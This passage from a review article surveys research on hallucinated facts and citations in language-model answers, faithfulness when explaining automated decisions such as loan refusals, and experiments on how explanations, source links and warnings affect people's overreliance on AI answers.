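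Fouilhé and colleagues' size effect therefore doesn't predict how these larger models behave. Training and instructions seem to matter more than size, although no experiment here varied size alone among the leading models. Suzgun and colleagues' results also suggest that current chatbots rarely override the evidence they retrieve, since the judges found that the model's own reasoning had done so in only about 1% of all answers.

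Supplying correct documents can make a model's answer more accurate, particularly if they are provided before it answers, but one bad page can replace a fact the model had right. Telling the model to rely on its training instead is a risky defence, because that would also preserve outdated facts. It may be better to ask the model to report any disagreement, with the date of each version, and let a person decide.

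### How much search helps a smaller model

Google's FACTS suite, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), has separate tests for recall, search and keeping to a supplied document. In the recall test, models must answer 2,104 short questions without tools, and the answers are in Wikipedia. The search test has 1,884 questions, many of which need several steps. One asks how many solo albums the person with the most followed Instagram account in 2017 had released before then. All models used the same search engine and averaged between three and five searches per question.

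| Model | Correct from recall | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 75.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 60.0% |

The second model in each pair is cheaper. It scored 32 to 43 points lower on recall but only 4 to 10 points lower with search. Search may not fully explain the smaller gap, because the two tests use different questions and the researchers filtered them differently. They kept a recall question only if five open models had all failed it, and dropped a search question if Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer it without searching.

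GPT-5 mini also gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 in the search test (9.6% versus 13.2%) because it abstained more often. Buyers who need explanations based mainly on retrieved facts may therefore not need the largest model.

In the third test, the model is given a document of up to 32,000 tokens and must answer using only that document. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%. Gemini 3 Pro, which led on both recall and search, scored 69.0%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. So a model may not write a reliable long answer even when it is given the right document.

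### Citations that don't support their sentences

HalluHard, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, checks whether cited sources support what a model writes. It starts from 950 questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding, and another model generates two follow-up questions in each conversation. The instructions require a citation for every factual claim. For the first three subjects, an automatic judge samples five claims from each response and fetches the full text of the cited sources, including PDFs. A claim fails if its source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim. In coding, a whole response fails if it contains an invented package, import or function call.

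| Failure rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average failure rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. Failure rates rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Claude on coding, though these increases could be due to chance.

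On the research questions, search removed most of the bad references but a smaller share of the unsupported statements. The share of Claude's claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, bad references fell from 28.1% to 6.4% and unsupported content from 73.8% to 51.6%. An editor who checked only whether each reference exists would therefore catch about 7 of the 30 faulty claims remaining in every hundred from Claude, and about 6 of the 53 from GPT-5.2.

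Fan and colleagues give an example of this fault. A model claimed that SimpleQA, the set of short questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge, and cited the paper that introduced it. The paper is real, but it stresses that the answers should not change over time.

One likely cause is that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, so they often lacked the full paper. Claude also cited encyclopedias more often than GPT-5.2, which cited more research papers, so Claude's lower failure rate may be partly due to sources that are easier to read.

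A failed claim isn't always false, because another source might support it. The questions are also deliberately hard, and human checkers agreed with only 87.9% of the judge's verdicts about content. Both models now have successors, so the pattern of faults is probably more useful than the exact rates.

### News and legal research

For the European Broadcasting Union's (EBU) *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. In its announcement, EBU (2025) reported major accuracy problems in 20% of responses, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76% of its responses, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing.

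Four months after that report appeared, the two Gemini models in Suzgun and colleagues' test came first and third. Newer models may explain part of the difference, but the two studies also measured different things. The journalists assessed complete answers and their sources, whereas the multiple-choice test mostly required a model to find one fact. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options for one day's questions in April 2026, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%, which is the more relevant figure for written explanations.

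The full report by the EBU and BBC describes improvements since an earlier BBC study. Their companion toolkit lists sourcing faults to look for, including invented links, unverifiable statements about a source, and news agency material credited to the outlet that republished it.

Some vendors of legal research tools, which search a collection of legal documents, promised citations free of hallucination. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested that promise in a preregistered study, *Hallucination-Free?*, and found that the tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 but still did so. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports rates of 17% for Lexis+ AI and 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and gives Westlaw's longer answers as one reason for the gap. According to the 2024 preprint of *Hallucination-Free?*, Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions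 accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. A third product, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI* (2026) warns that the study appears to cover older versions of these products, so it can't show how good they are now. HalluHard took most of its legal questions from the same study, and about a third of the legal claims from both newer models still failed with general web search. But those rates count claims instead of whole answers, so they don't show whether legal tools have improved.

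### Explaining another system's decision

The bank has to supply the record of why its scoring system turned down a particular applicant, because no web search can reveal it. The language model then puts that record into words. In the invented example below, the average applicant scores 60 and the bank approves loans at 50 or above. Each contribution is the number of points that one fact about this applicant added to or subtracted from the average score. SHAP, a common method for explaining predictions, produces figures of this kind.

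| Input | Applicant's value | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Income | £31,000 | +4 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 46% | −13 |
| Time in current job | 5 months | −8 |
| Missed payments in two years | 0 | +3 |
| Amount requested | £12,000 | −5 |

The contributions add up to −19, which gives a score of 41. A language model might turn the record into this explanation:

> Your application scored 41, and approval requires 50. The main factor was your debt payments, which take up 46% of your income and lowered the score by 13 points. Your five months in your current job lowered it by another 8, because frequent job changes suggest an unreliable income. After a full year in the job, you would have qualified.

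Every number matches the record, but the record contains no job history, and this could be the applicant's first job. The scoring system may have learned only that people who are new to a job repay less often. The language model added "unreliable income" from general knowledge, so the explanation is unfaithful even if economists would agree with it. An applicant who believes the explanation might send the bank proof of steady earnings, which the system would never use.

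The last sentence is also unsupported. Cancelling the 8-point deduction would raise the score only to 49. A year in the job might earn extra points instead, but the bank would have to rerun the scoring system with the new value to find out.

*Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues) measured errors of this kind in explanations of loan and diabetes predictions. For questions from real users, it compared answers from fixed templates with answers from a GPT model that was given the same material and told to add nothing. Nine AI experts and 11 laypeople rated the answers from 1 to 5. The "factual correctness" ratings measured faithfulness, meaning agreement with the supplied data. The table shows the experts' averages.

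| Material to explain | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each input | 4.55 | 2.35 |
| Changes that would alter the decision | 4.49 | 3.68 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 |
| Background text | 4.52 | 4.60 |

The language model did as well as the template when it only had to rephrase text. It did much worse with contributions, partly because the researchers had flipped the scale of the bar chart so that positive bars always pointed towards a good outcome. The prompt explained this, but the model sometimes still read the bars the usual way and reported a helpful factor as harmful.

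The study is small, with five language-model answers for each kind of material, and the experts agreed with one another on correctness little better than chance. The paper gives the model as GPT-4.1 in one place and GPT-4o in another. Both are old, and newer models may read such data better. The laypeople saw no significant difference in correctness between the two sets of answers overall, so their approval would have been a poor test of correctness.

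The experts still found the language model's answers more useful than the templates, scoring them 4.19 against 2.94. A sensible compromise is to use a template for the numbers and their direction, and the model to define terms and answer follow-up questions from approved text. If the model has to write about the numbers itself, giving it the phrase "lowered the score by 13 points" is safer than giving it a coloured bar or a bare minus sign.

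The same approach applies to recommendations. A film service that picks films by what similar viewers watched should give the model that fact, along with the films that linked those viewers to the user. If the model receives only titles and genres, it will almost inevitably explain the choice by genre, as in the example of *The Bourne Identity*.

### A procedure for supplying and checking facts

1. Supply the facts before the model writes. For a question about the world, this means the full text of dated sources, since a model may be unable to open a link. For a decision, it means the inputs, the result, the threshold, and the direction and size of each contribution. The instructions should tell the model to use only this material and to report anything missing or contradictory.
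2. Require a source for each claim. It helps to ask for the exact supporting passage as well as the link, or for the row of the record that a statement about a decision relies on. A simple program can then test whether the passage really appears in the source.
3. Check the support. Someone has to compare the passage with the claim and see whether both refer to the same thing, period and group, with the same degree of certainty. Causal claims need a source for the cause as well as for the facts on either side of it.
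4. Remove or mark what remains unsupported. Where the explanation needs the claim, the writer can label it as unconfirmed or say instead that the record gives no reason.

In Fan and colleagues' study, two postgraduates needed about ten hours to check some 120 claims about research papers, or around five minutes per claim. A second model can check the claims first, but a person should check those the conclusion depends on.

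In the loan explanation, step 3 would catch the clause "because frequent job changes suggest an unreliable income", since no row of the record mentions earlier jobs or a reason. The bank can delete that clause and keep the 8 points. It should also delete the promise about a full year, unless it runs the system again and confirms that the promise is true.

For the paragraph about Saturn's moons, the writer could give the model NASA's June 2026 entry and the University of British Columbia's releases. The first sentence would then say 293 moons instead of 145. The model couldn't find a passage in these sources to support the sentence about Halvorsen and Pike's paper, so that sentence would be removed. The writer could keep the collision as a suspected cause of Saturn's many small moons and link to the releases. The paragraph could also say that the supplied sources don't establish why Saturn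 has more moons than Jupiter.

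## Presenting explanations to people who cannot check them

A careful writer will still miss some errors, and few readers will spend five minutes checking each claim. A patient reading about a treatment, or an applicant reading why a bank refused a loan, usually has only the text to judge by. How the explanation is presented can affect whether a remaining error misleads them.

Researchers study how people respond to explanations they cannot check by showing them a mixture of right and wrong answers and measuring how often they accept each kind. Accepting a wrong answer is called overreliance. A change in presentation helps people judge answers only if it widens the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong ones. If both rates rise or fall by the same amount, people have only become more trusting or more suspicious.

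### Evidence that explanations mislead

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictitious chatbot. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants were not told which. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both an explanation and links.

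| What people saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

An explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about nine percentage points and of wrong answers by about seven, averaged over the versions with and without sources. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by four points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by eight. People accepted wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

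Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% when the answer came with an explanation.

Participants opened links for only about a quarter of the answers that had them, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who ignored the links and 20% when there were none. People who open links may be more careful, so the links may not account for the whole difference. The links also led to real and mostly accurate pages. Several participants wrote that links made an answer more credible, which would be a disadvantage if the links were irrelevant.

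In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated how likely it was that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini were correct. The 122 who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The other 179 read explanations written at three lengths and three levels of stated certainty, and they had more confidence in the longer ones even when the answers were no more accurate.

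*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations written to mislead. The 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true", saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. Some participants saw only a label, true or false, while others also saw an explanation. Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, and more than wrong labels alone. The comparison with labels is more informative because both gave the same wrong verdict and differed only in the explanation. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people from being misled.

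These explanations were deliberately deceptive, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary errors mislead people. But once a model has reached a wrong answer, it often produces similar arguments for it.

### People who cannot solve the problem themselves

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems whose answers their participants would struggle to check. They showed high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

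| What people saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the figure in the last column. It was highest when people saw only the answer, so the results don't support their conclusion that full reasoning and one-sided explanations increase it. One-sided explanations led people to accept slightly more wrong answers, but they increased acceptance of right answers much more.

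Only the version with arguments for and against clearly improved both acceptance rates. However, each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance.

### Evidence that explanations help

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the clearest benefit in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people, in four groups of 20, ten logical reasoning questions each from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5's suggested answers were right for six of the ten. Participants counted as recovering from a wrong suggestion if they rejected it and found the right answer.

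| What people saw | Accepted right suggestions | Recovered from wrong ones | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations made people more willing to follow good advice and better at rejecting bad advice. The group that saw the explanations was the only one to beat the model's own accuracy of 60%, but its members still failed to correct more than half of the model's wrong suggestions.

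Cohen and colleagues got a different result with visual puzzles that asked people to choose the missing panel of a pattern. Among 100 participants, those who saw a model's explanations accepted 84.2% of right suggestions but recovered from 16.2% of wrong ones. Those who saw probabilities instead of explanations recovered from 37.5% of wrong suggestions. The differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant, and the suggestions came from different models.

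A smaller experiment with 27 people separated the effect of the suggested answer from that of the explanation. Accuracy on the visual puzzles rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the suggested answer. When they then saw the explanation, accuracy stayed almost the same, at 48.8%, but their confidence rose for the first time.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to act as fact-checkers. For each of eight claims, participants saw an AI verdict, the model's certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened the documents behind the verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw no further explanation, another saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the model's certainty or uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents.

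| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can see the evidence. But people given reasons for the verdict still used wrong verdicts four percentage points more often, not far short of the seven-point rise in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Detecting a four-point rise reliably would take roughly 2,300 judgements of wrong verdicts per group, and each group made fewer than 300. People who could see the evidence rejected most wrong verdicts, but the study was too small to rule out a modest increase in overreliance.

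*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also reports mixed results. Explanations increased appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the benefit didn't come from catching more errors.

### Why the results differ

One likely reason for the difference is that readers can test some explanations more easily than others. An LSAT question supplies all the facts needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check each step of the model's argument. In a visual puzzle, the reader has to match a verbal description to shapes on the screen. Kim and colleagues' questions were about facts that most people don't know, so a false claim in an explanation would look much like a true one to most readers.

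The kind of error in an explanation matters for the same reason. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make the share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Danry and colleagues likewise found that people believed deceptive explanations less when the reasons didn't support the conclusion.

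Readers can sometimes catch a faulty step in an explanation without outside help, but seldom an invented date or an outdated count. This makes explanations that a model writes from stored knowledge hard for them to check, because the errors are often isolated facts that are consistent with the rest of the text.

Evidence also makes facts checkable, if people look at it. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 never opened any. Having the documents on the same page probably helped, as did the task, since participants were acting as fact-checkers and could choose to do more research. Someone who just wants to know whether to take a tablet with food may be more like Kim and colleagues' participants, most of whom never opened a link.

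Explanations can also make people less likely to look at the evidence. Participants who saw no explanation opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55–57% for those who saw one.

Whether readers can check an explanation doesn't fully account for how much it helps them. Readers could check both the experts' and the model's explanations of the LSAT questions, yet the experts' helped much less. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 46.7% of answers correctly from the answer alone and 58.9% with the full reasoning, so some explanations help even people who would struggle to check them. The experiments also differ in their participants, models and tasks, and none varied checkability, type of error and access to evidence together.

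### Measuring whether an explanation exposes errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a measure called error verifiability in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. It scores how well the reasoning or explanation shown with an answer helps a reader judge whether the answer is right.

To calculate the score, researchers sort answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether a reader judges it correctly without the justification. For each group, they measure how often a reader who sees the justification judges the answer correctly, then average the four rates. The figures below are invented.

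| Group of answers | Correct verdicts with the justification |
|---|---|
| Right, and judged right from the answer alone | 95% |
| Right, but judged wrong from the answer alone | 80% |
| Wrong, and judged wrong from the answer alone | 70% |
| Wrong, but judged right from the answer alone | 35% |

The average is 70%, so the score is 0.70. A reader who accepts everything gets 100% in two groups and 0% in the others, for a score of 0.5. Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure here because the same reader would be correct 90% of the time if the model were right on 90% of questions.

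Zhu and colleagues mostly used three small language models as readers. To check this choice, they had 19 students judge answers to competition mathematics problems, and found moderate agreement between the students and the models. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without justifications and 80.9% with them. With about 150 judgements of each kind, that difference could be due to chance, but the results provide no evidence that the justifications helped.

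Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to score lowest on how verifiable their justifications were, mainly because readers missed more of their errors. The measure may be somewhat unfair to strong models, because they make most of their mistakes on hard questions, where errors are difficult to spot whatever the explanation.

A comparison within one model, Tulu 3.1 8B, partly avoids this problem. Training on people's preferences between answers reduced how often readers caught the model's most plausible errors in school mathematics, from about 72% to 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such training makes all justifications more fluent, including those for wrong answers.

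Changing only the style of a justification didn't reliably help. Simplifying the language lowered scores on school mathematics by 0.06 to 0.08, perhaps because it removed steps a reader could have checked.

For mathematics problems, a model compared the justification with alternative answers to the same problem and rewrote it to point out where they disagreed. This raised scores for all three models tested, by 0.02 to 0.08. The method gave no consistent gain on factual questions, where scores rose only when a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim and the rewritten text marked the doubtful ones. These gains were also modest, at 0.03 to 0.09.

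### How people behave in use

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people, most of them students, as they used a chatbot to rank items for survival, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies and measured how many reached each person's final work.

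People who passed on few errors tended to read the task carefully first and edit whatever they pasted, while those who passed on many tended to skip the careful reading, copy whole sections and keep going back to the chatbot's replies. Some of this second group hesitated over an error and asked the chatbot about it, but accepted it anyway, so asking the same chatbot a follow-up question is a weak check. These are correlations, and the participants had limited time and were told to use the chatbot, so copying may have been more common than usual.

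Experience with an unreliable assistant doesn't necessarily make people cautious. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which people discussed reasoning questions with an adviser. The researchers told some AI advisers to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful adviser 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the unhelpful adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. In one experiment, people trusted AI advisers more than human ones (83% to 65%).

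People can learn from experience how far to trust a model only if they find out whether its answers were right. Someone who uses a chatbot to fix a printer finds out within minutes, but someone who asks why Saturn has so many moons may never find out.

Telling people whether a model's past answers were right doesn't show them which later answers are wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction and learned the right answer after each choice. Three quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong predictions more often, and their accuracy stayed about the same. An exploratory analysis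 suggested that the more persuasive versions slowed people down and made it harder for them to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

### Warnings and organisations' AI advisers

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews what happens when chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff give false information. It distinguishes between whether people suspect that an answer may be wrong, whether they check it, and whether it affects what they do. All 18 studies in its summary examined the effect on decisions, but only six looked at checking and two at suspicion. When a warning fails, it is therefore often unclear whether people ignored it or tried to check and couldn't.

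A general warning is easy to add, but Blanchard and colleagues found that it has the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study they reviewed, the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Describing where a particular system tends to fail worked better and helped people detect errors across three kinds of task.

General warnings worked better in an earlier experiment. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 people rated the accuracy of answers generated by GPT-3.5 from 1 to 5. About half saw a notice that the responses might contain inaccurate information. The notice lowered the average rating of answers with subtle inventions from 3.29 to 3.13, and of those with obvious inventions from 2.56 to 2.30. The average rating of true answers stayed at about 4.0.

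The warning widened the gap only slightly, and it helped least with subtle fabrications. All participants also had to judge accuracy, whereas someone booking a flight is focused on the booking.

A warning may not protect the organisation either. When a customer relied on false information from Air Canada's chatbot, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. A tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

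### Comparing the options

The table shows how much each way of presenting an answer changed acceptance, in percentage points. The baseline is participants in the same study who saw no explanation, except in the row for sources, which averages over answers with and without explanations.

| Presentation | Right answers | Wrong answers | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation arguing for the answer | +9 | +7 | Kim and colleagues |
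| Explanation arguing for the answer | +14 | +4 | Palod and colleagues |
| Links to sources | +4 | −8 | Kim and colleagues |
| Arguments for and against | +7 | −7 | Palod and colleagues |
| Reasons for the model's certainty | −1 | −3 | Warren and colleagues |

Linking to sources is the approach best supported by evidence. In a fairly large experiment, links led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Links help only if the pages settle the question, and when a model chooses its own citations, they often don't. Placing the relevant passage next to the claim should help more than a bare link, since most people won't click.

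Arguments for and against look about as good in the table, but the evidence for them is much weaker. They are also risky, because a model that has to argue against every answer will sometimes invent an objection to a correct one, and a reader who can't judge the objection may reject a sound explanation. It may be wiser to use them only for questions on which informed people disagree.

Stating uncertainty helps people only if the uncertain statements are wrong more often than the certain ones. Warren and colleagues arranged their claims so that the certainty percentage was unrelated to whether a verdict was correct. People still used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. A product that shows badly calibrated percentages will therefore change people's decisions without improving them.

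Two studies got different results on whether uncertain wording helps. Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of explanations to the model's own confidence, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues reworded the least confident justifications to sound uncertain and found almost no gain. Making every justification sound uncertain worked about as well. Steyvers and colleagues had chosen questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, so there were larger differences for the wording to convey. Most everyday answers may fall within a narrower range.

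Expressions of uncertainty may also be more effective in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but". *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research in which this wording reduced people's reliance on a model's answers. The paper also cites evidence that questions prompting people to reason about an answer helped them spot flawed claims. However, people tend to give lower ratings to interfaces that make them think.

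Showing several answers has been tested less directly. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that it helps with calculations, where disagreement between answers often reveals a mistake. Agreement between answers is weaker evidence of correctness when the question is about facts.

A plain explanation arguing for the answer can be worth giving, even though it leads people to accept more wrong answers. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of questions and people respond as they did to Theta. For every 1,000 answers, adding explanations would lead people to accept about 83 more right ones and three more wrong ones. The explanations would do more harm than good only if accepting a wrong answer were at least 25 times as bad as rejecting a right one. If the model were wrong on 20% of questions, the figures would be 70 and 13, and the threshold would drop to about five times. For advice on drug doses, accepting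 a wrong answer could well be more than 25 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

This calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate model the same way they treated Theta, which is far from certain. It also counts only the answers, and most of these experiments measured whether people accepted an answer, not whether they came to believe a false reason for it.

### Writing for a reader who has only the text

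Writers can make a conclusion easier to check by including the figures behind it. Anyone can test the arithmetic in "Saturn has 293 known moons and Jupiter 115, so Saturn has about two and a half times as many", whereas "Saturn has far more moons" gives readers no figures to work with. The figures themselves still need a date and a link.

Explanations should state uncertainty alongside the claim it concerns. A general notice that AI can make mistakes would give readers of the Saturn paragraph no reason to doubt the collision more than the tilted orbits. Describing the collision as suspected would show them which claim is less certain. Extra length can raise readers' confidence without good reason, which is another reason to keep explanations short.

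An organisation can compare ways of presenting explanations by planting errors in some of them and measuring which presentation leads people to accept fewer flawed explanations without rejecting more sound ones. Detecting a fall in acceptance of flawed explanations from 78% to 68% takes roughly 300 judgements of them for each presentation. Detecting a fall from 78% to 74% takes about 1,800.

A satisfaction survey could easily favour the wrong version, although it would be cheaper. In Palod and colleagues' study, people found 83% of the one-sided explanations helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, a higher share than for any other kind. DeepSeek-V3 had written those explanations afterwards to justify a different model's answers. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats how understandable an explanation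 seems, how useful it is for making decisions and how faithful it is to the model as three qualities that need separate tests.
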